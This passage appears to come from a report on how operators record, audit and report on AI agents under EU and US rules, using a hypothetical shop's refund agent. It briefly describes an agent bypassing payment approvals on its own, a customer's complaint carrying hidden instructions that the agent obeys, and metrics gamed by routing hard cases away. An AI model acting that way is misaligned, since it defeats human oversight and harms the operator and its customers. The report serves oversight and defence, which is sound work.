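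Deleting logs early can also hurt the company. Where the AI Office is the supervisor, it can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, so a provider that destroys its logs after six months loses evidence that might have cleared it. But data protection law lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. The shop could meet both demands by keeping approvals, amounts and configuration records for years and removing customers' names and messages much sooner.

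### Answering a regulator's request

A market surveillance authority may, if it gives reasons, ask a provider for everything needed to show that a high-risk system meets the rules, in an official EU language the authority can easily understand. It may also ask for the logs under the provider's control. Article 21 sets no deadline, so in practice the official who writes the request sets it.

Under Article 74, the authority may also see the data the provider used for training and testing, through a remote connection if necessary. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge conformity and has exhausted other ways of checking or found them insufficient. Leaving the code until last suits an agent fairly well, because an official trying to find out why a language model approved one customer and refused another would learn little from the code and more from the logs and tests.

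The Omnibus also allows bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, to obtain documents in machine-readable form through the market surveillance authority. If the shop's agent refuses instalments to people with foreign surnames more often than to others, a national equality body could ask for the evidence, and scanned pages would not be enough.

The company that built the underlying model will hold some of the information. If an authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model, it may ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office must then supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days, one of the few fixed deadlines in this part of the Act.

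### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether it still meets the requirements. Much of the data has to come from deployers. Under Article 26, a deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform both the authority and the provider or distributor.

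A serious incident starts a reporting deadline. The Act defines four kinds: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An instalment agent that unlawfully discriminated would qualify, but a month of slightly wrong refunds would not, even if the agent were high-risk.

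Article 73, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

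The article also forbids the provider, until it has told the authorities, to investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is in tension with the duty in Article 20 to take corrective action immediately. An engineer who finds that a prompt caused unlawful refusals will want to rewrite it right away. If the provider keeps the old prompt, the model version and the permissions in a configuration record, it can switch the agent off, notify the authority and repair the fault without destroying evidence an investigator needs.

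### Requests from the AI Office

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as the one the shop's agent runs on. Under Article 91, it may ask the model's provider for the documentation the Act requires and for any further information needed to judge compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information the Office wants and the deadline. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, so it is one of the few provisions in the Act under which a company may already have to answer questions about its AI.

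The Omnibus also made the Office solely responsible for most AI systems built on the provider's own model, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. An agent that a model developer sells under its own name would normally be in the first group. The Office can ask for evidence by simple request or by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. It must answer a formal decision, and the Office can add payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The Office can also inspect premises, demand explanations of how a system works, and order a company to retain data.

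An order to retain data cannot recover a log that the company has already deleted. The Office's role also doesn't cover the whole chain. If the shop bought its instalment agent from the model's developer for that purpose, the Office would supervise the developer, while the national authority would supervise the shop as deployer. One complaint could then lead to two differently worded requests for records that two companies hold. Agreeing beforehand on case numbers and time stamps would help the shop and the developer match their records.

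### US states regulate the model developers

The state laws in the table cover frontier developers and mostly require them to publish and report information. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It also requires reports on "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that neither law requires independent audits.

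Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. The act requires any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the framework and audit duties.

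MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists what auditors would evaluate as whether the developer follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. The developer must also publish a summary. This is assurance in the accountants' sense, with an outside practitioner and intended users. But the main criterion is a framework the developer writes, so a modest framework is easier to satisfy than an ambitious one.

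Lawyers disagree about how far the three states' laws form a single regime. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, since developers will offer the same models in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine seems closer to the truth on publishing and incident reports. The Illinois audit may in practice cover other states too, because a developer with one safety programme for the whole country can hardly have only the Illinois part audited.

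As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. An operator should confirm that a bill has become law before adding it to the table.

The shop gains little direct evidence from any of this. From 2028 it may be able to read an audit summary for the company whose model it rents. The shop could learn from the summary whether that company keeps its promises about catastrophic risk, but not whether the agent paid €340 without approval.

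### Voluntary practices for agent incidents

The most relevant US federal document for agents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which contains ten practices but creates no duty. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order told the executive branch to use the new term.

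The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but deployers can also use the practices. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines the central term, "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions, such as unauthorised financial transactions, that compromise the operator's limits on its task or the arrangements for human oversight. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it.

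Suppose the refund agent pays €340 without approval. If it bypassed the approval step on its own, the payment could be a control incident. If a customer hid an instruction in the complaint and the agent followed it, the agencies would count the action as instructed, and the shop would be dealing with an attack. The bank's records look the same in both cases. The shop can tell them apart only if the trace contains the full text of the complaint, and even then it may be hard to determine what caused the payment.

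The document is not the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents, although National Law Review calls it that. CISA (2026) and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had already released guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, on 1 May. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's version, the agencies advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value tasks altogether. The shop could follow this advice by using an ordinary script to refund orders cancelled within an hour, which would leave it with fewer agent decisions to give evidence about.

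The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, under the voluntary October practices, operators should preserve model weights and the environments where the agent ran, as far as an investigation needs them. They should also confirm that logging works before restarting an agent. The agencies ask for voluntary reports of incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA, but any existing legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA still applies. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so it gives customers and insurers no right to demand records.

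There is still no federal guide to what an agent's log should contain, so operators have to decide for themselves. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to study how logging should change, which could lead it to update its log-management guide to cover forensic evidence and the origin of data.

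### A rule that has long required prompt records

Securities firms have had this kind of duty for decades. The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep ledgers and similar books for six years, and order records and business correspondence for three. They must keep the records in an easily accessible place for the first two years. When SEC staff ask, the firm must promptly provide legible, true, complete and current copies.

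The SEC explained what it meant by "promptly" when it revised its record-keeping rules in 2001. A firm should generally produce readily available records on the day of the request, and agree a timetable with the regulator if the request is unusually large or complex. It may not delay so that its compliance department can read the records first. A firm can meet this standard only if it has organised its records in advance.

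For many years, the SEC also required firms to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since amendments in 2022, a firm may instead keep an audit trail that lets it recreate an original record if someone changes or deletes it. The trail must show when each change happened and, if a person made the change, who made it.

The rule probably already covers some agents. If a broker-dealer's agent writes to clients about their orders, the messages look like business correspondence, and the rule's purpose doesn't suggest an exception for software. But the rule is meant to preserve records, so it doesn't require the firm to show that the advice in them was good. It also may not cover the agent's intermediate steps, such as a search whose results it ignored, which an investigator would want to see.

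### Customers and insurers

Any customer in the EU can ask the shop for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the shop has one month to answer. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex or there are many requests. A customer who thinks the agent treated her unfairly can therefore get part of the trace of her own case without a lawyer. She has no right to see the other 59,999 cases in the quarter, so she cannot check the error rate under Claim 2.

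Business customers' and insurers' rights to evidence depend on their contracts. For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider and the suppliers of its model, tools and other components, setting out the information and technical access they must give. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. For other systems, the parties have to work out such terms themselves. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the May workshop identified a need for stronger contract provisions on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. Participants also warned that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce later. A contractual right to the original records is therefore much more useful than a right to a rerun.

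A request for evidence can arrive after the retention period has ended. The insurer in the earlier example asked in November about the first two weeks of June, and a shop that kept its traces for exactly six months would still have had them. If the insurer had asked in January, the traces would have been gone, even though the shop had kept them for as long as the AI Act would require of a high-risk system.

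### Yearly reports and records on demand

These duties differ in what sets them off, and so in how a company has to organise its records.

| What sets off the duty | Examples | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar | The Illinois audit | Records that an auditor can examine once a year |
| An incident | AI Act Article 73, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Traces and configuration records that staff can find and understand within days |
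| A request | AI Act Articles 21 and 91, the GDPR, SEC Rule 17a-4, a contract | Records ready at any time, including records of periods long past |
| Nothing, because the duty never stops | Monitoring under AI Act Articles 26 and 72 | Measurements throughout the system's life |

A yearly report meets only the requirement in the first row. A company that prepares for its Illinois audit each winter by collecting documents from a dozen teams could pass the audit and still fail to explain a July incident within New York's 72-hour deadline. But records that staff can find within three days will also serve an annual auditor.

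None of these laws requires continuous assurance. Article 72 comes closest because it requires monitoring for as long as the system lasts, but the provider judges its own system, with no outside assessment required. Illinois requires an outside assessment, but only once a year and only for the largest developers. ETSI, a European standards body, has a voluntary specification for continuous auditing, TS 104 008. No law in the table requires even an annual check of the refund agent.

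Any further duty on the shop would probably come from its insurer. The policy might require the shop to hand over the traces and approvals for any fortnight in the past 18 months within ten working days of a request, and to report any change of model within five. The shop would then have to keep its traces for at least 18 months, three times the AI Act's minimum for logs, and be able to justify keeping them that long to a data protection authority.

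## Writing claims with tests, thresholds and expiry dates

An insurer can judge a fortnight of traces only against claims the shop made beforehand, and the shop's two claims are still too loose for that. The agent could satisfy Claim 1, that it makes no payment above €200 without approval, by splitting a larger payment into smaller ones. Claim 2, that at most 1% of refunds are wrong, doesn't count customers who were wrongly refused a refund, so the error rate could fall just because the agent refused more people.

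ETSI's specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), describes how to turn such statements into measurements that software can repeat. ETSI offers this procedure as a way to meet the aims of the EU's AI Act. It acknowledges that the Act does not prescribe the procedure, but expects future European standards to require something similar.

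### From requirement to measurement

The operator first lists every requirement the system must meet in one document, the conformity specification. These can come from laws, technical standards, contracts and the operator's own policies. Where they conflict, law takes priority over harmonised European standards, which take priority over industry practice and internal policy. Suppose the shop's policy gives customers 10 days to return a dishwasher bought online, and consumer law gives them 14. The conformity specification must use 14, and an agent that follows the shop's policy and refuses a return on day 12 has made a mistake.

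The operator then works down from each requirement to a measurement. For Claim 2, the result might look like this:

| Stage | What the operator writes down | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Quality dimension | The aspect of the system at stake | Accuracy |
| Risk | What could go wrong | The agent pays too much, pays too little or refuses a valid claim |
| Requirement | A checkable rule, with a test frequency | At most 1% of each month's refund decisions are wrong, tested monthly and after every change of model |
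| Metric | A quantity, its unit and a threshold | Wrong decisions as a share of all decisions, at most 1% |
| Measurement | The method, the data and how long to keep the results | Two reviewers judge a random sample against a written rule, and the shop keeps the results for 18 months |

ETSI requires the quality dimensions to include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and the avoidance of unwanted bias. The shop can use this list to find what its claims miss, because neither claim covers whether the agent refuses some groups of customers more often than others.

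The operator must justify each threshold by the system's intended use and setting. A limit of 1% allows 600 wrong decisions a quarter, or €24,000 in losses if each costs the shop €40. The shop could defend that limit by showing that its staff made about as many mistakes when they handled refunds. The operator must also identify what makes the measurement uncertain, including any AI in the testing tool. If the shop uses a language model to check the refund decisions, it needs to know how often that model is wrong.

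Two provisions allow difficult issues to be left out of the assessment. A source of requirements qualifies only if somebody can derive metrics from it, so "treat customers decently" is left out unless the shop finds a way to measure it. Also, once the operator accepts a risk, it is no longer part of the assessment. An insurer would benefit from asking for the list of accepted risks along with the results.

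One of ETSI's examples shows how a sensible requirement can turn into a doubtful number. An invented company has an AI assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. The requirement is that no personal data appear in clear text in the assistant's answers or logs. The metric is the proportion of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects such data, and the threshold is 0.5%. The scan runs weekly and whenever the company deploys a new version. The sample report gives a rate of 0.3% and the status "conformant".

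So the requirement allows no leaks, but the threshold allows one in 200. ETSI gives two reasons for this. Scanners raise false alarms, which often makes a threshold of zero impractical, and the company's engineers had documented a leak rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. But the metric doesn't distinguish false alarms from real leaks, so the 0.3% might consist entirely of either, and it omits the leaks that the scanner missed. At the shop, 0.3% of 60,000 cases would be 180. Somebody could read those to count the real leaks, and could plant invented addresses in the logs to find out how many the scanner misses.

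### Triggers, cycles and reports

The people who will rely on the results review and approve the method before the first measurement. They review and approve it again only when the system, its data or the requirements change significantly, but they see the results often. Approving the method first is good because people argue more honestly about what counts as a wrong refund before they know how many there were.

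ETSI distinguishes planned triggers, such as a scheduled date or a system update, from reactive ones, such as a drop in performance or a security anomaly. Each trigger starts a cycle in which software collects the evidence, compares the measurements with the thresholds, maps any failures to the requirements they breach and produces a report. If something failed, the operator corrects it, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

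In another example, a retailer uses a model to forecast demand. An index of how far current data have drifted from the training data reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20. The model's status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)" on 7 August, with retraining planned by 15 August. The example does not specify whether the retailer should keep ordering stock from the forecasts during that week. The operator of an agent that pays out money needs to decide in advance whether the agent can keep making payments while it is non-conformant. Retraining also produces a new model, which starts another cycle.

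In a self-assessment, the provider reviews the report and records the system's status itself. In a third-party assessment, the provider gives the report and the evidence to an outside body, which reaches its own conclusion. The provider and the outside body can exchange data automatically, and a certification body could use the same connection to renew or revoke a "living certificate".

The third-party path offers limited independence because, as on every path, the operator chooses the scope, leads the choice of metrics and runs the measurements. The outside body verifies or formally accepts those choices. If it only accepts them, it is assessing the operator against criteria the operator chose. Self-assessment is even further from what accountants mean by assurance.

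### Joining claims in a safety case

ETSI's procedure links every result to a requirement, but a link does not explain why the result is enough. A safety case is meant to explain this. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. It usually contains a main claim, narrower claims that support it, evidence for each narrower claim, and the assumptions on which the argument depends.

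Suppose the shop's main claim is that the refund agent's mistakes will cost it no more than €30,000 a quarter. Claim 1 caps refunds at €200 per order unless an employee approves more, and Claim 2 caps the agent's wrong decisions at 600. But 600 mistakes of €200 each would cost €120,000, so these two claims don't establish the main one. The shop also has to show that the average mistake costs about €40. And it needs a claim about its employees, because Claim 1 doesn't cap mistaken refunds that they approve.

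The argument also holds only if the agent has no other way to give customers money. If the agent can issue vouchers too, both claims may still pass their tests while the main claim becomes false. A list of test results would not reveal this, but a reader of the safety case could ask about it.

Anthropic's Risk Report, which makes eight claims, takes a similar form. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal covers safety cases for training. These are harder to make than safety cases for release because the argument has to hold while the model keeps changing.

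A well-written safety case can persuade people without being sound, and its author usually wants the system to run. Readers can check the argument by looking for a situation in which all the evidence is true but the main claim is false.

### One score or several

A company with 300 agents cannot ask its board to read 300 safety cases. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, propose a method that reduces many checks to one result. It multiplies each check's success rate by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. It then repeats this at each higher level until it reaches the main claim. The same arithmetic works for any set of rules, so a company could use it for both Australian guidelines and the EU's AI Act.

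The worked example is an invented firm with 2,000 people that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent called PolicyHelper. The main claim is that the two systems "maintain data protection and adversarial resistance throughout their lifecycle".

| Part of the claim | Weight | Score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 0.60 | 85% | 80% | Pass |
| Resistance to manipulation | 0.40 | 77% | 80% | Fail |
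| Whole claim | | 81.8% | 80% | "Green with Exceptions" |

The second part failed mainly because the agent followed instructions hidden in text it was reading (prompt injection) in 3 of 10 attempts. The claim covers both data protection and resistance, so it should fail if either part fails, but averaging the scores lets one make up for the other. If the firm finished labelling its sensitive files, one data check would rise from 78% to 100%. The agent could then follow hidden instructions in 6 of 10 attempts and the whole claim would still pass, at 80.5%.

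The result also depends on what each level passes up. Lupo and colleagues describe this as a success or failure in one place and as a success rate in another, and the example uses rates. If the two parts had instead passed up a 1 (success) and a 0 (failure), the total would have been 60%, well below the threshold.

Lupo and colleagues recognise that averaging can hide a local failure. They propose checking each part separately, recording an exception when one fails and requiring the firm to fix it. That helps people who read the exceptions. But a director with 300 coloured status lights will probably read the red ones first, and may miss an exception when the overall result is still green.

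Srivastava rejects a combined score and gives each claim one of four statuses: supported within stated limits, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A refuted claim that matters to the decision blocks full deployment, whatever the status of the other claims. This keeps bad results visible and avoids weights that nobody can justify. However, it makes agents with different problems hard to rank, and somebody has to read the whole record. A named person must still make a single decision on whether to deploy, restrict, repair or stop the system, or refer the decision to someone more senior.

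A combined score is probably good enough for deciding which of 300 agents to look at first. The shop should report Claim 1 and Claim 2 separately when deciding whether a particular agent may continue to pay customers.

### How often to test

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking parts of a system more often the faster they change. They propose a thorough review of areas such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, a review after each event such as a release or an incident, and continuous automated checks of configuration and behaviour. At the shop, an auditor might look once a year at how employees approve refunds, and a script might compare the agent's permissions with the approved list every hour.

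Brundage and colleagues point out that the size of the risk matters as well as the speed of change. The shop can use its own losses to work out roughly how often it needs a new estimate. In the earlier example, the agent's error rate rose to 3%, which cost the shop about €590 a day. If the shop can bear €20,000 of such losses, it has about 34 days to notice the problem and stop it. A monthly estimate is then just frequent enough, provided the reviewers finish within four days.

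Frequent monitoring cannot replace tests designed to make a control fail. If a daily script finds no unapproved payment above €200, the result could mean that the payment service blocked the agent or that the agent never tried to make one. Srivastava therefore treats monitoring and deliberate challenges to controls as separate activities. For the most serious risks, he suggests daily automated checks, monthly retests of controls, and a 90-day limit on permission to run the system. He offers these figures as illustrations, without supporting data.

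Between tests, people rely on conditions that may change. Brundage and colleagues propose live certificates that would name these conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the system. They point to aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. They also want companies to warn auditors of coming changes, and auditors not to overreact. Readers would soon ignore suspensions if trivial changes triggered them.

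### An evidence register

Srivastava's framework, published in November 2026, includes a register in which each entry links a piece of evidence to the claim it supports. The entry includes a configuration record, the test's conditions, date and uncertainty, an owner, a review date and, if needed, an expiry date. It also lists the components the evidence depends on and classifies each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral.

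When a component changes, the operator classes the change as a patch, a minor change or a major one, and looks up the effect:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that nobody may use the evidence for a new decision until someone repeats the test, though it can support the existing permission until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means that the evidence no longer supports the claim, which becomes unresolved if no other evidence supports it. If the permission to run the agent relied on evidence now marked "retest" or "invalid", the person who gave that permission must reconsider it.

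The register is most useful to operators who understand their own systems, and it can mislead those who don't. If an entry lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest. But if the operator lists five dependencies and omits a sixth, a change to the sixth appears to have no effect. An operator who wants to avoid retesting can also label everything peripheral, so an outside checker should question the dependencies before looking at the results.

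The framework is a proposal by one person, Srivastava, who states that nobody has validated it empirically. Software for the register exists only as a demonstration script, and his worked example, a refund agent, uses invented figures.

### The refund agent's records

The shop can now rewrite its claims and enter the evidence for them. The new Claim 1 covers the total paid on an order, so it also covers split payments, and the new Claim 2 counts refusals. The forced requests and the daily match support Claim 1, but they have separate entries because they depend on different things.

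| | Claim 1: forced requests | Claim 1: daily match | Claim 2: reviewed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent pays more than €200 in total on an order only after an employee has approved that total | The same | At most 1% of each month's refund decisions are wrong, including refusals |
| Test | A tester sends 40 unapproved requests straight to a copy of the payment service, each taking an order above €200 in one sum or several | A script compares the bank's records with the times of the approvals | Two reviewers who do not run the agent judge 2,000 random decisions from January |
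| Threshold | No request paid | No order above €200 without earlier approval | 1%, after allowing for sampling error |
| Result | 0 of 40 paid | 0 of 600 orders in January | 12 wrong (0.6%), and 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.97% |
| Configuration | Payment service 4.2, limit rules 11 | The same, with model A and prompt 31 | Model A, prompt 31, refund policy of 1 October |
| Critical dependencies | Payment service, approvals database, tools that can give customers money | Approvals database, tools that can give customers money | Model, prompt, refund policy |
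| Relevant dependencies | None | Model, payment service | Tools that can give customers money |
| Peripheral dependencies | Model | Prompt | None |
| Date of evidence | 12 January | 31 January | 10 February |
| Review by | 12 April | 28 February | 10 March |
| Expires | 12 July | 30 April | 10 May |
| Other triggers | Any unapproved payment above the limit | The same, or a day on which the script did not run | Complaints rise by half in a week |
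| Owner | Head of payments | Head of compliance | Head of customer service |
| Known gaps | The copy may differ from the live service | Does not show whether the employee read the case | Reviewers see only what the trace contains |

On 1 March, the shop replaces model A with model B, which is a major change. The payment service enforces the limit, and the forced requests in the January test never passed through the model, so the test evidence needs only a review. The head of payments checks that model B has no new tools or access rights and that it sends amounts in the same format. If both are true, the January result is still valid.

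The daily match needs a retest because its existing results come from when model A was running. The script is already due to run the next morning, and within two weeks it will have checked about 280 large payments by model B. Claim 1 remains supported throughout, though by slightly less evidence than before.

Claim 2 loses its only evidence two months before the expiry date, because the 12 mistakes were model A's and model B may make more, fewer or different ones. The claim becomes unresolved, meaning the shop doesn't know whether model B is worse.

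The shop could have prepared for this in February by giving model B a few thousand recorded complaints, with the payment tool switched off, and having the reviewers judge its decisions. This test is quick and harmless but incomplete, because the recordings contain no reply if model B asks a customer for something model A never requested, such as a photograph. The shop could then let model B handle 5% of new cases for 30 days, or about 1,000 cases, while model A handles the rest.

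A small pilot is suitable when the shop can correct the agent's mistakes, but an agent that handles only one case in twenty can still do irreversible harm. Srivastava therefore requires any restriction meant to address a serious risk to include a proven control outside the model that blocks that particular harm.

Srivastava's own example treats the limit differently. It claims that a check on the server rejects refunds above the limit whatever the model produces, yet it lists the model as a critical dependency of the evidence. A major model update therefore invalidates the evidence and leaves the claim unresolved. Srivastava describes these dependencies as illustrative assumptions. They would make sense if the agent sent the test requests, since a new model might find routes that the old one never tried. But if the tester sends the requests directly, as at the shop, discarding the result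 seems too cautious.

Other changes affect the shop's evidence quite differently:

| Change | Forced requests | Daily match | Reviewed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction in the prompt (patch) | No effect | No effect | Review |
| Update to the payment service (minor) | Retest | Review | No effect |
| New rules on who gets a refund (major) | No effect | No effect | Invalid |
| New voucher tool (major) | Invalid | Invalid | Retest |

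The voucher tool weakens Claim 1 more than the new model does, because the tool bypasses the payment service. An operator who retested only after model updates would miss this problem.

### When a change is material

The register leaves the operator to decide whether a change counts as patch, minor or major, and version numbers are a poor guide. Even a developer can misjudge a change, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Financial auditors have materiality thresholds, but Brundage and colleagues point out that AI has no agreed equivalent.

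The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", which it defines without a numeric threshold. A change after release qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. The same change can therefore require a new assessment from one provider but not from another that planned for it.

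The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed this idea further for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

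The shop could agree on a similar plan with its insurer, even though the refund agent is neither a high-risk system nor a medical device. The plan might allow a new version of the same vendor's model if reviewers find the error rate acceptable on recorded cases and the shop can restore the old version within an hour. It would exclude a higher limit, new purposes such as credit decisions, and new tools that can give customers money. The main advantage is that the shop sets the requirements for a new model before anyone is impatient to launch it. However, a plan can cover only changes that somebody thought of, and vendors don't always announce theirs.

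Small changes can also add up. Suppose the shop edits the prompt every week, and each edit raises the error rate by 0.05 percentage points. Five edits would take the rate from 0.8% to 1.05%, above the limit in Claim 2. Srivastava acknowledges that his register does not model this and advises operators to set a limit on accumulated changes. The shop could treat every fifth patch as a minor change. It should also compare each new version with the last one it tested in full, because comparing it with the previous week's version will nearly always show only a small change.

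### When the measure becomes the target

Once an insurer's premium depends on the error rate, the shop has a reason to lower that rate in whatever way is easiest. In ETSI's example of leaked personal data, a less sensitive scanner would lower the reported leak rate without preventing any leaks. At the shop, a manager could define "wrong" more narrowly, or tell the agent to pass every difficult case to an employee. The manager need not be dishonest to do this, since there may be a decent reason for each change.

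Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the questions, metrics and pass marks before anyone sees the results, and allowing auditors to choose metrics themselves. This makes it harder to change the criteria afterwards, but the shop can still optimise for them. Checking a second metric is often enough to detect this. If the error rate falls from 0.8% to 0.4% while the share of cases that the agent hands to employees rises from 5% to 20%, the agent may be no better at refunds and may simply be handling only the easy ones.

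## Recording what the agent did so that others can trust the record

The two reviewers who judged the shop's January refunds saw only what the traces contained, and the daily match relied on recorded approval times. If entries are missing or edited, both results could be wrong, however carefully the shop wrote its claims. The shop therefore has to decide what goes into a trace and give outsiders a way to check that nobody has changed the traces or left anything out.

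### The fields of a trace

We assume that a case at the shop produces 12 log entries on average. For the broken coffee machine, these might be the complaint, the order lookup and its result, the policy lookup and its result, the agent's decision, the request for approval, the approval, the payment instruction, the payment service's confirmation, the message to the customer, and the closing of the case. Each entry needs only some of the fields below, but a reader should be able to answer every question from the whole trace.

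| Field | Question it answers | In the coffee-machine case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model identity | Which agent acted, and which model was behind it? | The website's refund agent, running model A |
| Configuration record | What rules and permissions were in force? | Prompt 31, limit rules 11, payment service 4.2 |
| Source of the instruction | Who asked for this? | The customer, through the complaint form |
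| Inputs | What information did the agent have? | The full complaint, a photograph and the order |
| Tool calls and arguments | What did the agent try to do? | Pay €340 on this order |
| Approvals | Who allowed it, and what exactly did they allow? | Employee 14 approved €340 on this order |
| Effects | What actually happened? | The payment service confirmed a payment of €340 |
| Errors | What failed, and what did the agent do next? | The first payment call timed out, and the agent tried once more |
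| Time | In what order did things happen? | Approval at 10:02, payment at 10:03 |
| Links to other agents | Who else acted on the same matter? | The delivery agent had no case on this order |

An approval entry has to name the order and the amount. If it records only that employee 14 clicked "approve" at 10:02, a faulty agent could use an approval for €240 to pay €340. The independent researcher Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, adds that a checker must be able to verify the approver's identity, role and authority, how long that authority lasted, and which version of the policy applied.

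Requests and effects need separate entries because some requests fail. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) found that 40 of 3,548 requests to edit a file (1.1%) in logs of coding agents had no recorded success. A log of requests alone would show those 40 edits as done. At the shop, such a trace could show money as paid while the customer is still waiting for it.

Timestamps alone don't reliably show the order of events. If the payment service's clock runs two minutes slow, a payment made at 10:03 is recorded as 10:01, before the approval at 10:02. The payment entry should therefore also include the identifier of the approval it relied on.

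Timing is also a poor way to tell which agents worked on the same matter. Khan and Kumar K S found 24 pairs of coding-agent sessions in which one session used a file the other had written. A rule that linked any two sessions less than ten minutes apart found only 6 of these pairs, because the median gap between writing a file and reusing it was 8.8 days. The shop's refund and delivery agents may act on the same dishwasher days apart, so both should record the order number.

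### Unfinished standards

Two efforts to standardise such logs were still incomplete in the summer of 2026. The first is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. Voting on its draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June.

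The 2025 draft describes a log entry in general terms, as a timestamp, a source, an event type, the data and a severity level. Operators choose which events to log according to risk, so two operators with different risk assessments could keep quite different logs. But the draft requires them to explain and justify their choice in the technical documentation, along with the accuracy of their timestamps and any limits they set for privacy. They must also specify how the system handles failures, such as a full log memory. An auditor can learn a lot from these explanations, especially if the log turns out to be missing something.

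The European draft standard EN 18229-1 is closer to the AI Act. *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German electrotechnical association VDE, explains that the draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and that its drafters intend it to become a harmonised standard. Providers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. BSI published the British edition of the draft, *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 28 May. The standard would matter more for the shop's instalment agent than for the refund agent.

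The other effort comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for data about what software is doing. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets names for an agent's identifier and version, the conversation, errors, the model requested and the model that produced the response. The two models can differ. In one of OpenTelemetry's examples, a program requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". An operator who records only the requested model may not notice when the vendor changes the version behind that name.

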